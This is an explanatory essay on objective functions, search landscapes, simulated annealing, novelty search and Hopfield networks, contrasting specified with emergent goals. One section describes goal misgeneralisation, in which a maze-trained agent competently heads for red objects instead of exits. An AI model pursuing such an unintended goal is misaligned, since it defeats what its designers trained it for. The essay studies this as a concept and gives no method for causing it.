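# Objective functions as goal specifications: how defined goals differ from emergent ones

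## Objective functions, landscapes and goals

An objective function assigns a number to each option in a set, and someone then looks for the option with the largest or smallest number. A delivery company planning its routes might try to minimize the total distance driven, and an engineer designing a bridge might try to minimize the weight of steel. Mathematics, economics and engineering all use objective functions, and machine learning depends on them, because training a neural network means searching for settings that give an objective function a low value.

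An objective function is exact and usually written by a person, so people often treat it as a statement of the resulting system's goal. This is accurate for some systems, such as a route-planning program that computes the length of each route it considers and keeps the shortest. Other systems were shaped by an objective function that they never compute themselves, and when circumstances change they may steer towards an outcome that no one specified. Distinguishing these two kinds of system requires a few terms, most of them from the study of optimisation.

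### Spaces, neighbours and landscapes

The *state space* is the set of all configurations that a system or candidate solution can take. For a host seating eight guests in a row, it is the set of 40,320 possible seating plans. An *objective function* f assigns a number f(x) to each state x. The host might count the pairs of adjacent guests who dislike each other and look for a plan with a low count. Minimising f is the same as maximising −f, so the choice between them is a matter of convention.

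The host also needs a *neighbourhood*, a rule for which states are one step apart, because the count doesn't show which plans lie close together. If one step means swapping any two guests, every plan has 28 neighbours. The state space, the objective function and the neighbourhood together make a *landscape*, which *Visualizing Multimodality in Combinatorial Search Landscapes* (Sánchez-Díaz and Mengshoel, 2025) writes as a triple (X, f, N). Once states have neighbours, we can speak of slopes, peaks, valleys and plateaus. An *optimiser* is a process that moves through the space towards better values of the function. The host becomes one by swapping two guests whenever the swap lowers the count.

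The host eventually reaches a plan that no single swap improves. Such a plan x is a *local optimum*, meaning that f(x) ≤ f(y) for every neighbour y of x. At a *global optimum*, the inequality holds for every y in the space. A plan with two quarrelling pairs can be a local optimum even though a plan with none exists, because the first swap on any route to the better plan leaves the count unchanged or raises it. A problem can have many local optima. Sánchez-Díaz and Mengshoel analyse 2,511 of them for the problem of choosing which inputs a classifier should use to assess credit applications.

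They also note that a landscape depends on the algorithm, because the algorithm determines the neighbourhood. If a host swaps only guests in adjacent seats, the landscape changes even though the guests and the count stay the same. Each plan then has seven neighbours instead of 28, and the host can get stuck on a plan that a swap between the two ends of the row would have improved.

### One ranking, many landscapes

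The numbers can also change while the order of the states stays the same. *Inventory of the 12 007 Low-Dimensional Pseudo-Boolean Landscapes Invariant to Rank, Translation* (Liefooghe and Verel, 2026) gives a small example in which the states are the four two-bit strings, neighbours differ in one bit, and the task is to minimise either of two functions.

| State | f₁ | f₂ | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
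| 01 | 1.0 | 2.9 | 1 |
| 11 | 3.0 | 3.1 | 2 |
| 00 | 4.0 | 3.6 | 3 |
| 10 | 9.0 | 3.7 | 4 |

Both functions rank the four states in the same order, with 01 first. If the goal is to reach the best state, f₁ and f₂ express the same goal. In general, an order-preserving rescaling applies a strictly increasing function to every value of f. This preserves the best state and every local optimum, because their definitions depend only on comparisons between values. Infinitely many functions exist on these four states, but Liefooghe and Verel count only 75 distinct rankings, including ties.

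Rescaling changes the slopes. A step from 01 to its neighbour 11 raises f₁ by 2.0 and f₂ by 0.2. A hill climber that always moves to the best neighbour visits the same states under both functions, given the same starting point and random numbers. Simulated annealing, a search method that sometimes accepts a worse state, may not, because the probability of accepting a worse state depends on how much worse it is. With the same settings, it is more likely to accept the step from 01 to 11 under f₂.

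Methods that follow a gradient, the direction and steepness of the slope at a point, are also sensitive to the landscape's shape. *LM-CMA* (2015), a paper on an optimiser that relies only on comparisons, notes that such an optimiser performs identically on f and f³, while a gradient method does not. For example, the function x² has slope 2x, and its cube x⁶ has slope 6x⁵. Both have their minimum at 0. At x = 2 the slopes are 4 and 192, and at x = 0.1 they are 0.2 and 0.00006. A procedure that moves downhill by a tenth of the slope goes from 2 to 1.6 on the original curve. On the cubed curve it goes from 2 to −17.2, further from the minimum than where it began, and from 0.1 it hardly moves. One goal can therefore have many landscapes, and an optimiser that succeeds on one may fail on another.

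### Loss, reward, utility, fitness and energy

Writers on optimisation use all five of these words more or less interchangeably for an objective function. Elsewhere each word has a narrower meaning, and the meanings differ in what the function assigns a number to.

| Function | What it scores | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | A setting of a neural network's weights, on training data | The average error of a network's house-price estimates |
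| Reward | An agent's behaviour during training | A point each time a game-playing program clears a level |
| Utility | Outcomes, as an agent ranks them | Chocolate ice cream above vanilla, vanilla above none |
| Fitness | The reproductive success of an organism or a genetic variant | The number of a rabbit's surviving offspring |
| Energy | The state of a physical system or of a network | The height of a ball in a bowl |

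A loss function scores each possible setting of a neural network's weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its output, so it compares possible networks rather than possible events in the world. The everyday meaning of "goal" is closer to utility, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* describes as measuring, for each outcome, "the extent to which that outcome is preferred, or preferable, to the alternatives".

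People often confuse reward with utility. The essay *Utility versus Reward function* separates them by their inputs. A reward function takes the actions and observations so far and gives the agent a number after each step. A utility function takes states of the world, and the agent never receives a value from it but can only act to make some states more likely. The LessWrong reference page *utility function* adds that an agent's high utility for chocolate ice cream measures only how strongly it pursues chocolate compared with other things, not some further good it hopes to get from the chocolate.

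In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains agents by reward, many researchers take reward as a general account of goals. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, quote the "reward hypothesis", which holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected total of a received signal. The hypothesis concerns what a reward function can express and leaves open what an agent trained on it will pursue.

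When chance is involved, the only changes to a utility scale guaranteed to preserve an agent's choices are positive affine transformations, which multiply every utility by a positive number and add a constant. Suppose an agent assigns utilities of 0 to no ice cream, 5 to vanilla and 8 to chocolate, and chooses by expected utility, the average of the utilities weighted by their probabilities. It prefers vanilla for certain, with an expected utility of 5, to a coin toss for chocolate or nothing, with an expected utility of 4. Doubling every utility and adding 5 preserves this choice, since the expected utilities become 15 and 13. Squaring the utilities keeps the three outcomes in order but reverses the choice, since vanilla now has an expected utility of 25 and the coin toss has 32. A companion entry on rivals to expected utility, also in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the formal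 statement.

Rescaling individual rewards can also change which behaviour has the highest total. Three rewards of 1 beat a single reward of 2, but if each reward is squared before they are added, the single reward wins by 4 to 3. A designer who rescales each reward may therefore change the goal, whereas rescaling the final total changes only the landscape.

### Policies and training distributions

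A *policy* is the rule by which an agent chooses actions from what it observes. A commuter who takes an umbrella whenever the sky is grey follows a policy. In modern reinforcement learning, a neural network usually computes the policy, and training adjusts the network's weights so that the policy earns more reward. The *training distribution* is the range of situations from which the training examples or episodes come. A learner driver who practises only on dry roads in daylight has a narrow training distribution, and the lessons do not determine how that driver will brake on ice.

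Mikulik's essay *Utility ≠ Reward* (2019) uses a thought experiment to show why the range matters. A trainer rewards an agent for reaching the exit of a maze, and the exit door is red in every training maze. The trainer then freezes the policy and moves the agent to mazes with blue exits and red objects elsewhere. The agent might still find the exits, it might break down and walk into walls, or it might competently go to the red objects every time. Researchers call this last outcome *goal misgeneralisation*, where the agent stays competent in new situations but pursues a different goal from the one rewarded in training. Training could not have exposed the difference, because going to the exit and going to red things earned the same reward.

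Mikulik attributes the gap between defined and emergent goals to when the reward is used. In standard training, the policy selects each action without access to the reward, which the training procedure uses only between actions to adjust the policy. The reward function alone is therefore weak evidence of what the policy represents, though Mikulik allows that the policy may still contain an accurate representation of the reward.

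### Success metrics and target states

*Two Notions of a Goal*, a LessWrong post of December 2025, distinguishes two meanings of "goal". A *target state* is a state of the world that an agent's actions aim to achieve. A *success metric* is a quantity that the agent uses to represent whether a state is valuable. For a person, eating a nice ice cream might be a target state, and the success metric is the value conveyed by the resulting biological reward signal. In reinforcement learning, the success metric is the number that the reward function returns, and the target states are the states that the trained policy steers the agent towards.

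According to the post, an agent typically acquires its target states by optimising for a success metric. It updates its estimates of how much various states will contribute to the metric, then acts to reach the states it rates highly. Both processes continue together if the agent never stops learning, but once training ends, the agent only acts, and its target states remain those set by the last update.

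Expected utility theory makes the distinction easy to miss because the same function ranks the states that the agent would like to reach and is the quantity that the agent maximises. This suits an economist who can take a person's preferences as given, but it is less helpful for explaining how an agent acquired its preferences.

A goal can have a metric or a target state without having both. "As much money as possible" is a metric with no target state, since there is no highest possible balance. For a target state with no metric, *On Goal-Models* gives the example of a rocket fixed on a target, which does not calculate how bad it would be to miss on one side or the other. The essay also describes an architect who may work steadily towards an ideal cathedral without being able to give a meaningful score to how far a given cathedral falls short of it.

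The reinforcement learning example is less settled than the ice-cream one. *Two Notions of a Goal* uses "success" to mean success from the agent's perspective, not the designer's, as its author explained in a later comment. But the designer normally writes the reward function, and it is disputed whether its output ever counts as success for the agent.

### Specified and emergent goals

A *specified goal* is the goal expressed by an objective function that someone wrote down, such as the host's count of quarrelling pairs. An *emergent goal* is an outcome that a system reliably steers towards although no one wrote it into an objective function, as with the red objects in Mikulik's maze. A trained system can also learn to steer towards exactly what its designers specified, and within the training distribution an observer may be unable to tell whether it has learned the specified goal or an emergent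 one.

Not everything that an optimiser produces has an emergent goal, because having one requires the system to steer reliably towards an outcome. Mikulik's example is the bottle cap, which people have heavily optimised for a purpose but which pursues nothing itself. Reliably reaching an outcome is not sufficient. A ball released anywhere on the side of a bowl ends up at the bottom, which makes the bottom an *attractor*, a state that a system moves to from many starting points. But a ball that meets a ridge stays behind it, while a commuter who finds a road closed takes another. *Goal-directedness* is the degree to which steering towards some outcome explains a system's behaviour, so the commuter is much more goal-directed than the ball.

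To establish what kind of goal a particular system has, it helps to ask three things of it.

1. Over what space does the function range? A loss function ranges over weights and a utility function over outcomes, so a low loss is not in itself a fact about what a network will bring about.
2. What evaluates the function, and when? The host counts quarrels at every swap. A training procedure computes reward during training and may never do so again, and in natural selection nothing need compute fitness at all.
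3. What does the system steer towards when conditions change? As long as every exit was red, the agent in the maze gave the same answer whether its goal was the exit or the colour. The blue doors forced the two apart.

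## Simulated annealing and novelty search, where a program searches the landscape directly

When a program searches its landscape directly, as a route planner does, the specified goal is the program's actual goal. The planner's objective function gives the length of each candidate route, and the planner uses those lengths to decide where to look next. If someone loads a new map, the planner computes lengths from the new distances and searches for routes that are short on that map.

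A program that searches the landscape directly may compute the right objective throughout and still fail to reach its goal, because it can get stuck far from the best state.

### Descent on a row of seven positions

Suppose a program is looking for the cheapest of seven positions in a row.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | 5 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

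The program starts at position 1 and can move one position to the left or right. If it accepts only moves that lower the cost, it goes to position 2 and stops there, because position 2 costs 3 and its neighbours cost 5 and 4. Position 6 is the best, with a cost of 1. To get there from position 2, the program would have to accept a move that raises the cost by 1 and then another that raises it by 2.

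### Simulated annealing

Simulated annealing sometimes accepts uphill moves, which lead to a state with higher cost. It is named after the heating and slow cooling of metals and crystals. Kirkpatrick, Gelatt and Vecchi (1983), in *Optimization by Simulated Annealing*, compared pure descent to cooling a molten substance very fast, which leaves a crystal full of defects or a glass with no crystalline order. Slow cooling gives the atoms time to settle into an arrangement with lower energy. In the search method, cost takes the place of energy, and a number T, called the temperature, controls how readily the program accepts a worse state.

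1. Start from any candidate, with T high.
2. Pick a neighbour at random and compute Δ, the neighbour's cost minus the current cost.
3. If Δ is zero or negative, move to the neighbour.
4. If Δ is positive, compute exp(−Δ/T) and draw a random number between 0 and 1. Move if the random number is smaller, and otherwise stay.
5. After many such proposals, lower T and continue. Stop when the candidate no longer changes.

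The expression exp(−Δ/T) means the constant e, about 2.718, raised to the power −Δ/T. It is close to 1 when the climb is small compared with the temperature and close to 0 when the climb is large. For the two climbs between position 2 and position 4, it gives these chances of acceptance:

| Rise in cost | T = 2 | T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (position 2 to 3) | 0.61 | 0.14 |
| 2 (position 3 to 4) | 0.37 | 0.02 |

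If the program proposes the two climbs one after the other, it accepts both with probability 0.22 at T = 2 and 0.0025 at T = 0.5. It may also turn back between the two. If it proposes left and right equally often, it takes about 47 proposals on average to get from position 2 to position 6 at T = 2, and nearly 1,900 at T = 0.5.

At a high temperature, however, the program doesn't stay where it should. Kirkpatrick and colleagues note that, at a fixed temperature, the acceptance rule leads to a Boltzmann distribution, in which the share of time spent in a state is proportional to exp(−cost/T). In the long run, the program spends only 36% of its time at position 6 when T = 2, compared with 85% when T = 0.5. Cooling lets the program move freely at first and settle later. A travelling salesman demonstration on the website Fourmilab multiplies the temperature by 0.9 at each stage, which would take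 T from 2 to below 0.5 in 14 stages.

If simulated annealing cools slowly enough, its chance of ending at a global optimum approaches 1. This guarantee has little practical use, since cooling that slowly usually takes longer than checking every candidate.

The temperature also determines how much the objective matters. At T = 100, the program accepts a climb of 2 with probability 0.98, so it moves almost at random even though it computes the cost of every position it considers. An objective steers a search only if it affects which moves the program makes, and in annealing this effect grows as T falls. The effect depends on the temperature relative to the costs, so doubling every cost and T together changes nothing.

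### New neighbours, same objective

If the program can also jump three positions at a time, it can reach positions 2 and 4 from position 1, and it moves to position 2 as before. From there it can jump to position 5, where the objective value is 2, and then step to position 6, the best position. Plain descent now gets there without accepting an uphill move.

As with the seating plans, the new neighbourhood has changed the landscape but not the goal. Positions 2 and 6 were both local optima with single steps, but with jumps of three, position 6 is the only local optimum, and descent reaches it from any starting point.

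A designer can therefore fix a failing search without changing its objective by giving each state more neighbours, but the search must then examine more states at each step. In the extreme case, where every position is a neighbour of every other, no search can get stuck, but finding the best neighbour means checking the whole space. That is easy with seven positions but infeasible for most practical problems.

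### The travelling salesman

The travelling salesman problem asks for the shortest tour that visits each of N cities once and returns to the start. With 20 cities, there are about 6 × 10¹⁶ different tours. The objective function is the tour's total length.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues treated two tours as neighbours if reversing one section turns the first into the second. Reversing the section B–C–D in the tour A–B–C–D–E–F, for example, gives A–D–C–B–E–F. This replaces the links A–B and D–E with A–D and B–E and keeps all the others, so the change in length is

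Δ = d(A,D) + d(B,E) − d(A,B) − d(D,E),

where d is the distance between two cities. The program needs only four distances to decide whether to accept a move, however long the tour is.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues used simulated annealing to find short tours of up to 6,000 cities placed at random in a square. At the time, the largest travelling salesman problem in the plane with a published exact solution had 318 cities. They chose their unit of length so that the typical distance between a city and its nearest neighbour stayed the same as they added cities. Always going to the nearest unvisited city gave an average step of 1.12 units, while annealing gave an average of 0.95 or less.

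They also placed 400 cities in nine clusters with empty gaps between them, and recorded the tour at four temperatures.

| Temperature | Average step | Condition of the tour |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 2.06 | Disordered within clusters, but few long steps across gaps |
| 0.8 | 1.52 | As few long steps as possible, in an arrangement that still changes |
| 0.4 | 1.06 | Arrangement of the long steps settled |
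| 0 | 0.78 | Paths within the clusters settled too |

The program thus settled the route between clusters before the details inside them. Under the acceptance rule, as the temperature falls, moves that add a long step become improbable sooner than moves that add a little distance within a cluster.

Always going to the nearest city produces a tour that is easy to improve on. Johnson and McGeoch (1997), in *The Traveling Salesman Problem*, report that older local search methods typically come within 3–4% of the shortest tour, and that the best of them, published by Lin and Kernighan in 1973, typically comes within 1–2%. Annealing therefore has less room to improve on older methods here than it may have on other problems. All these programs minimise the same function, so they have the same goal and differ in how close they get to it and how long they take.

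A program that optimizes a written objective also disregards anything the objective omits. Kirkpatrick and colleagues used annealing to divide a computer's circuits between two chips. They wanted few signals to cross between the chips, because crossings are slow. By that measure alone, the best design puts every circuit on one chip, which usually has no room for them. They therefore added a second term, the square of the difference between the two chips' circuit counts, multiplied by a coefficient λ. With λ = 1, a split of six circuits and four adds 4 to the objective, so it beats an even split only if it has at least five fewer crossings. Without the second term, the program would have optimized its objective just as well but produced a useless design. Designers who write rewards for trained agents face the same difficulty.

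### Deceptive landscapes

In the row of seven positions, a single change to the neighbourhood removed the obstacle. Often nobody knows which change would help, and the landscape is *deceptive*, meaning that following the objective tends to lead a search away from the goal or into a dead end it is unlikely to escape.

*Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) gives the example of a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens around a person's fingers when they pull. To get free, the person must first push their fingers further in. An objective function that scored each position by how far the fingers had come out would penalise that first push. Lehman and Stanley call such intermediate states "stepping stones" and argue that an objective function often fails to reward them.

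Similarly, suppose a designer scores a robot in a maze by its straight-line distance from the exit at the end of a run. A robot in a dead end, with only a wall between it and the exit, gets an excellent score. To do better, it would have to turn back and take a long detour, but a robot that completes only part of the detour scores worse than one that stays in the dead end.

The editorial *To know the objective is not (necessarily) to know the objective function* (2018) attributes such failures to confusing the objective with the objective function. The objective here is to reach the exit, and the objective function is the distance to the exit, which someone chose as a measure of progress. In the terms introduced earlier, the exit is a target state and the distance is a success metric. The distance is zero at the exit, so the designer has specified the right goal. But a search makes nearly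 all its decisions elsewhere in the maze, where the robot with the shorter distance may not be the one closer to success.

### Searching a maze for novelty

Lehman and Stanley proposed *novelty search*, which favours candidates that behave differently from earlier ones, whether or not they come closer to the goal.

They tested it on simulated robots in two mazes, one harder than the other. Each robot was controlled by a small neural network, which took readings from six sensors for the distance to the walls and four for the direction of the exit. Its two outputs controlled turning and driving. The search ran on NEAT, an evolutionary algorithm that keeps a population of networks, breeds new ones from those with the highest scores, and gradually adds nodes and connections. The state space therefore consisted of networks rather than places in the maze.

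In each evaluation, a robot moved around the maze for a fixed time, and the program recorded where it ended up. A robot that finished within five units of the exit counted as a solution. Lehman and Stanley compared three ways of scoring the networks and kept all other settings the same:

- In the objective-driven search, the score was a constant minus the distance from the robot's final position to the exit.
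- In the novelty-driven search, the score measured how far the final position lay from those of other robots.
- In the control, each network received a random score.

The novelty score of a robot x is

ρ(x) = (1/k) · [dist(x, μ₁) + … + dist(x, μₖ)],

where μ₁ to μₖ are the k robots that ended closest to x, and dist is the square of the distance between two final positions. The program looks for these neighbours in the current population and in an archive of past robots that were highly novel when they first appeared.

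For example, suppose k is 2 and three robots have ended 1, 2 and 3 metres along a corridor. A fourth robot that ends at 6 metres is 3 and 4 metres from its two nearest neighbours, so it scores (9 + 16)/2 = 12.5. If it had ended at 2.5 metres, it would have scored 0.25.

This formula does not include the exit. To determine when to stop, the program checks whether each robot has reached the exit, but this check does not affect which networks breed.

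| Maze | Objective-driven | Novelty-driven | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 runs | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 3 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two walls removed | 2 of 100 | 5 of 100 | – |

Both searches always solved the medium maze, but novelty search needed an average of 18,274 evaluations and the objective-driven search 56,334. In the hard maze, the objective-driven search succeeded three times (four, according to a later passage in Lehman and Stanley), about as often as random scoring. Novelty search almost always solved the hard maze with the same underlying algorithm, networks and number of evaluations.

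The bottom row of the table shows a limit of novelty search. With two walls removed, a robot could leave the maze and keep reaching new places on the empty ground outside without learning anything about corridors. Novelty search solved this maze in only 5% of runs. In the enclosed mazes, the walls limited the number of new places a robot could reach, so the search eventually reached the exit.

The novelty score compared the places where robots ended, which could have given the search a hint, because the task is to end in a particular place. To test this, Lehman and Stanley recorded each robot's position at up to 200 moments during its run and compared the whole paths, which makes the space of possible behaviours vastly larger. The search still solved the hard maze consistently, with no significant loss of speed.

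Novelty search also depends on how each robot's behaviour is described. It solved the hard maze in 11 of 40 runs when each robot was described only by its distance from the exit. Two robots on opposite sides of the exit then count as the same if they are equally far from it, so the search may discard one that has found a useful corridor. Dividing the maze into a grid of 16 squares and treating robots in the same square as identical did much less harm. The search took about three times as long as usual but still solved the maze, because robots in distant places still counted as different.

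Lehman and Stanley also evolved controllers for a simulated two-legged robot to walk as far as possible in 15 seconds. The early robots all fell over, and an objective that rewards distance favours those that fall furthest forward. Novelty search, which compared the robot's position second by second, produced walkers that averaged 4.04 metres over 50 runs, while the objective-driven search averaged 2.88 metres. The best walker covered 13.7 metres with novelty search and 6.8 metres with the objective-driven search.

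Lehman and Stanley warn that these results don't make novelty search a better optimiser in general. The 2018 editorial objects that nothing in the method drives it to find the global optimum efficiently, or at all. Lehman and Stanley acknowledge that nothing in it favours refining a solution once it has found one, so they suggest using novelty to find a rough solution and an objective function to improve it. The editorial instead suggests keeping an objective function and searching for a better one, which might combine the distance to the exit with the distance from the start and the number of collisions with walls.

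### Is novelty an objective?

An obvious objection to the title *Abandoning Objectives* is that novelty search has an objective, namely novelty. The program scores every candidate for novelty and breeds from those with the highest scores. Lehman and Stanley write that the method "explicitly maximizes novelty", and on the same page that it proceeds "with no explicit objective".

The usual reply is that novelty depends on what the search has already visited. In the corridor example, the robot that ended at 6 metres scored 12.5. If two more robots end at the same spot, the next one to finish there has two neighbours at a distance of zero and scores 0, even though it behaved the same way as the first. Novelty is therefore not a fixed function of the candidate, whereas the cost of position 6 in the row of seven is 1 however often the program visits it. Novelty search also has no fixed landscape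 with a peak to climb, because visits to a spot lower its score.

The objection still holds in a modified form if a state includes the archive and the current population as well as the robot, because novelty is then a fixed function of the state. The two robots at 6 metres received different scores because they belonged to different states. Any score that depends on history can become an ordinary objective function if the state includes that history, so whether novelty search "has an objective" depends partly on what counts as the state.

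The program's behaviour does not depend on that choice. Someone wrote the novelty score, and the program evaluates it on each candidate and acts on the result, so novelty is a specified goal in the full sense. The exit was not written into the score, and it does not seem to be an emergent goal either, even though novelty search reached it in 39 of 40 runs. A system with an emergent goal steers towards it reliably, and the result with two walls removed suggests that this search was steering only towards places where no robot had ended before. Without the stopping check, it would have continued past the exit in the enclosed maze as well.

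All this applies to the program that runs the search. The robots' networks don't compute distance or novelty scores, and what a network steers towards after the program selects it is a separate question.

### Objectives that depend on the agent

In *Subjective functions*, Gershman (2025) takes the dependence on history a step further. In his proposal, an agent chooses its own goals using a function that depends on features of the agent. He calls this a *subjective function*, in contrast to an objective function, which applies in the same way to any agent.

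His main example is *expected prediction error*. The agent picks a goal state g and receives a reward of 1 when it is in that state and 0 otherwise. The value V of the goal is the total reward that the agent can expect under its current policy, with later rewards counting for less. The agent doesn't know V exactly but has an estimate of it, V̂. After each step it can compute a prediction error

δₜ = Rₜ + γV̂ₜ₊₁ − V̂ₜ,

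where Rₜ is the reward at step t, V̂ₜ is the estimate at that step, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The error is positive when things turn out better than the agent predicted. Adding up the discounted errors gives

(R₀ + γV̂₁ − V̂₀) + γ(R₁ + γV̂₂ − V̂₁) + …

Each estimate after the first is added once and subtracted once, so these terms cancel as long as the agent holds its estimates fixed while it computes the sum. This leaves the discounted total of the rewards minus V̂₀. The expected prediction error is therefore V − V̂, the amount by which the agent underestimates how well it would do.

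Suppose a goal has a true value of 0.6 and the agent estimates it at 0.2. The expected prediction error is 0.4, which makes the goal attractive. As the agent pursues the goal, its estimate rises to 0.6, the error falls to 0, and the agent turns to something else. An equally able agent that had estimated 0.6 from the start would never have found the goal attractive. An agent that maximised value alone would have no such reason to move on, and according to Gershman it would repeatedly choose the nearest achievable goal. He also considers combining value and prediction error, so that a familiar goal keeps part of its value.

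Like a novelty score, expected prediction error shrinks with experience. Novelty falls because other robots have ended in the same place, while expected prediction error falls because one agent's estimate has improved. Novelty therefore falls equally for every candidate that ends in that place, but expected prediction error can differ between two agents in identical surroundings. The measures also differ for unreachable goals. If an agent knows it cannot achieve a goal, both V and V̂ are 0 and the goal does not attract it, however unusual the goal is.

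Gershman concedes that any problem in his framework can become an ordinary one with a larger state space and a fixed reward function. A theorist can similarly redraw the boundary between an animal and its environment so that hunger, which seems internal, counts as part of the environment. He defends the two-level description on practical grounds, because an agent that has chosen a goal can plan in a much smaller space. The proposal is still theoretical, and he says it is not yet a fully worked-out algorithm.

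The designer of such an agent would write the rule for choosing goals, but the goals would depend on the agent's history. Someone who knew the rule could predict that the agent would stop pursuing whatever it had mastered. Predicting its next goal would also require knowing what it had learned.

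## A Hopfield network, whose landscape is read off from its behaviour

Unlike a travelling salesman program, which has its objective function in its code, a Hopfield network is not given a function to minimise. Its parts follow a simple local rule. Yet an analyst who knows the connections between the parts can find a quantity that falls every time the network changes state. This quantity is the height of the landscape that the network descends, and no part of the network computes it.

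Hopfield (1982), in *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities*, proposed the network as a model of memory. His example is a memory that retrieves the full reference to a physics paper by Kramers and Wannier from the fragment "& Wannier, (1941)". He pointed out that a physical system with many stable states can do something similar. If it starts near one of those states, it moves to that state and so fills in whatever was missing or wrong.

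### Units, weights and updates

The network consists of N units, each in state +1 or −1. (Hopfield mostly used 1 and 0, for neurons that fire or stay silent, but +1 and −1 make the arithmetic easier.) The *weight* wᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection from unit j to unit i. The weights are symmetric, so wᵢⱼ = wⱼᵢ, and no unit connects to itself.

1. Pick a unit i at random.
2. Add up its input from the other units, hᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼsⱼ, where sⱼ is the state of unit j.
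3. Set sᵢ to +1 if hᵢ is positive and to −1 if it is negative. If hᵢ is zero, leave the unit as it is.
4. Repeat until no unit changes.

A positive weight pulls two units towards the same state, and a negative weight towards opposite states. The weights stay fixed, whereas they vary across the landscape of a loss function. The state space therefore consists of the 2ᴺ possible arrangements of +1 and −1, and two arrangements are neighbours if they differ in one unit.

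The quantity that falls is the *energy*,

E = −½ Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ.

The ½ corrects for the double sum counting every pair of units twice. A pair adds −wᵢⱼ to the energy if its two units agree and +wᵢⱼ if they differ, so the energy is low when, for most of the strong connections, the units agree if the weight is positive and differ if it is negative.

### Why no update raises the energy

Suppose unit i updates. Only the terms that contain sᵢ can change, and because the weights are symmetric these terms add up to −sᵢhᵢ. The input hᵢ stays the same during the update, since the unit has no connection to itself. If the unit goes from sᵢ to a new state sᵢ′, the energy therefore changes by

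ΔE = −(sᵢ′ − sᵢ)hᵢ.

If the unit keeps its state, ΔE is zero. If it goes from −1 to +1, the bracket equals 2, and the update rule allows this only when hᵢ is positive. If it goes from +1 to −1, the bracket equals −2 and hᵢ is negative. In both cases, the flip lowers the energy by twice the size of hᵢ. The network can therefore never return to a state it has left, and because it has finitely many states, it must eventually stop changing. It stops at a local minimum, where no single flip would lower the energy.

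No unit computes E, which depends on every weight and every state. Hopfield introduced the formula to prove that the network settles, and the network would behave the same way if nobody had found it.

A unit does compute something related, because hᵢ determines how much flipping the unit would change the energy. The travelling salesman program likewise needed only the change in length. If a program with E in its code considered one unit at a time, in the same order as the network, and accepted only flips that lower E, it would pass through the same states as the network, so an observer who saw only the sequence of states could not tell which was running.

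### One stored pattern, two minima

A designer stores a pattern p by setting each weight to wᵢⱼ = pᵢpⱼ. For four units and the pattern (+1, +1, −1, −1), the weight is +1 between units 1 and 2 and between units 3 and 4, and −1 for the other four pairs. The energy of a state then depends only on how many units differ from the pattern.

| Units flipped | Number of states | Energy | Where the network goes |
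|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −6 | Stays |
| 1 | 4 | 0 | To the stored pattern |
| 2 | 6 | +2 | To the stored pattern or its reverse |
| 3 | 4 | 0 | To the reversed pattern |
| 4 | 1 | −6 | Stays |

If the network starts at (+1, −1, −1, −1), for example, unit 2 is wrong. Its input is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, so it flips to +1 when its turn comes, and the energy drops from 0 to −6. The inputs to the other three units keep them unchanged, so the network always recovers from a single error.

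With two errors, every unit's input is opposite in sign to its state, so the first unit to update will flip. If that unit was wrong, one error remains and the network settles into the stored pattern. If it was right, there are now three errors and the network settles into (−1, −1, +1, +1), the stored pattern with every sign reversed.

The reversed pattern is as deep a minimum as the stored one, although the designer specified only the latter. The weights depend only on which units agree with each other. Reversing all the signs doesn't change which units agree, so the storage rule produces the same weights from either pattern.

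### Mixture states

To store several patterns, the designer adds up the weights that each pattern would give on its own. This can create extra minima called *mixture states*, which combine features of several stored patterns. The smallest convenient example has eight units and three patterns.

| State | Units 1–2 | Units 3–4 | Units 5–6 | Units 7–8 | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern A | + + | + + | + + | − − | −20 |
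| Pattern B | + + | + + | − − | + + | −20 |
| Pattern C | + + | − − | + + | + + | −20 |
| Majority of the three | + + | + + | + + | + + | −12 |

In the bottom row, each unit has the sign that most of the patterns give it. The energy there is higher than at the stored patterns, but flipping any one unit raises the energy to −10 or +6, so the network stays there. Reversing one or more of the patterns before taking the majority gives other mixtures, eight in all. A designer who stores three patterns therefore gets 14 minima, including 11 they did not ask for.

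The network can settle into one of the mixtures even when it starts very close to a stored pattern. Suppose it starts at pattern C with one error, in unit 4. The network recovers C if unit 4 updates before unit 3, but if unit 3 updates first, unit 3 flips to match unit 4 and the network ends at the mixture. The two outcomes are equally likely.

Hopfield also found unrequested minima in simulations. He stored five random patterns in networks of 30 units and started the networks from random states. About 85% of the runs ended at a stored pattern or its reverse, 5% ended very close to one, and the remaining 10% ended in stable states "of no obvious meaning". He didn't analyse these states further, but some were probably mixtures of stored patterns.

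Intended minima can also disappear. When Hopfield stored 15 random patterns in a network of 100 units and started it at each of them, about half the runs stayed within five errors of the pattern and the rest drifted far away. He put the limit at about 0.15N patterns for a network of N units. Two patterns that differed in only 10 of the 100 units often merged into a single minimum. The list of stored patterns therefore doesn't reliably predict where a network will settle, and an analyst has to work out the landscape from the weights.

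### Networks with no such function

The proof relied on symmetric weights. Take two units with w₁₂ = 1 and w₂₁ = −1, so that unit 1 copies unit 2 while unit 2 takes the opposite state to unit 1. Starting from (+1, +1), the states follow one another like this:

(+1, +1) → (+1, −1) → (−1, −1) → (−1, +1) → (+1, +1)

The cycle never ends. No function of the state can fall at every step, because it would have to be lower on returning to (+1, +1) than it was at the start, even though the state is the same. The energy formula gives 0 for all four states, so the landscape is flat. No program that accepts only moves that lower a written function could cycle like this.

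When Hopfield simulated networks of 30 units with random asymmetric weights, most runs still reached a stable state. Others alternated between two states or wandered in a small region around one state. All 50 runs with one set of weights ended in one of two or three ways. Hopfield argued that this happens because the change in energy at each flip has two parts, one always negative and the other random with an average of zero. The network therefore behaves roughly like a symmetric one at a temperature above zero, as in simulated annealing.

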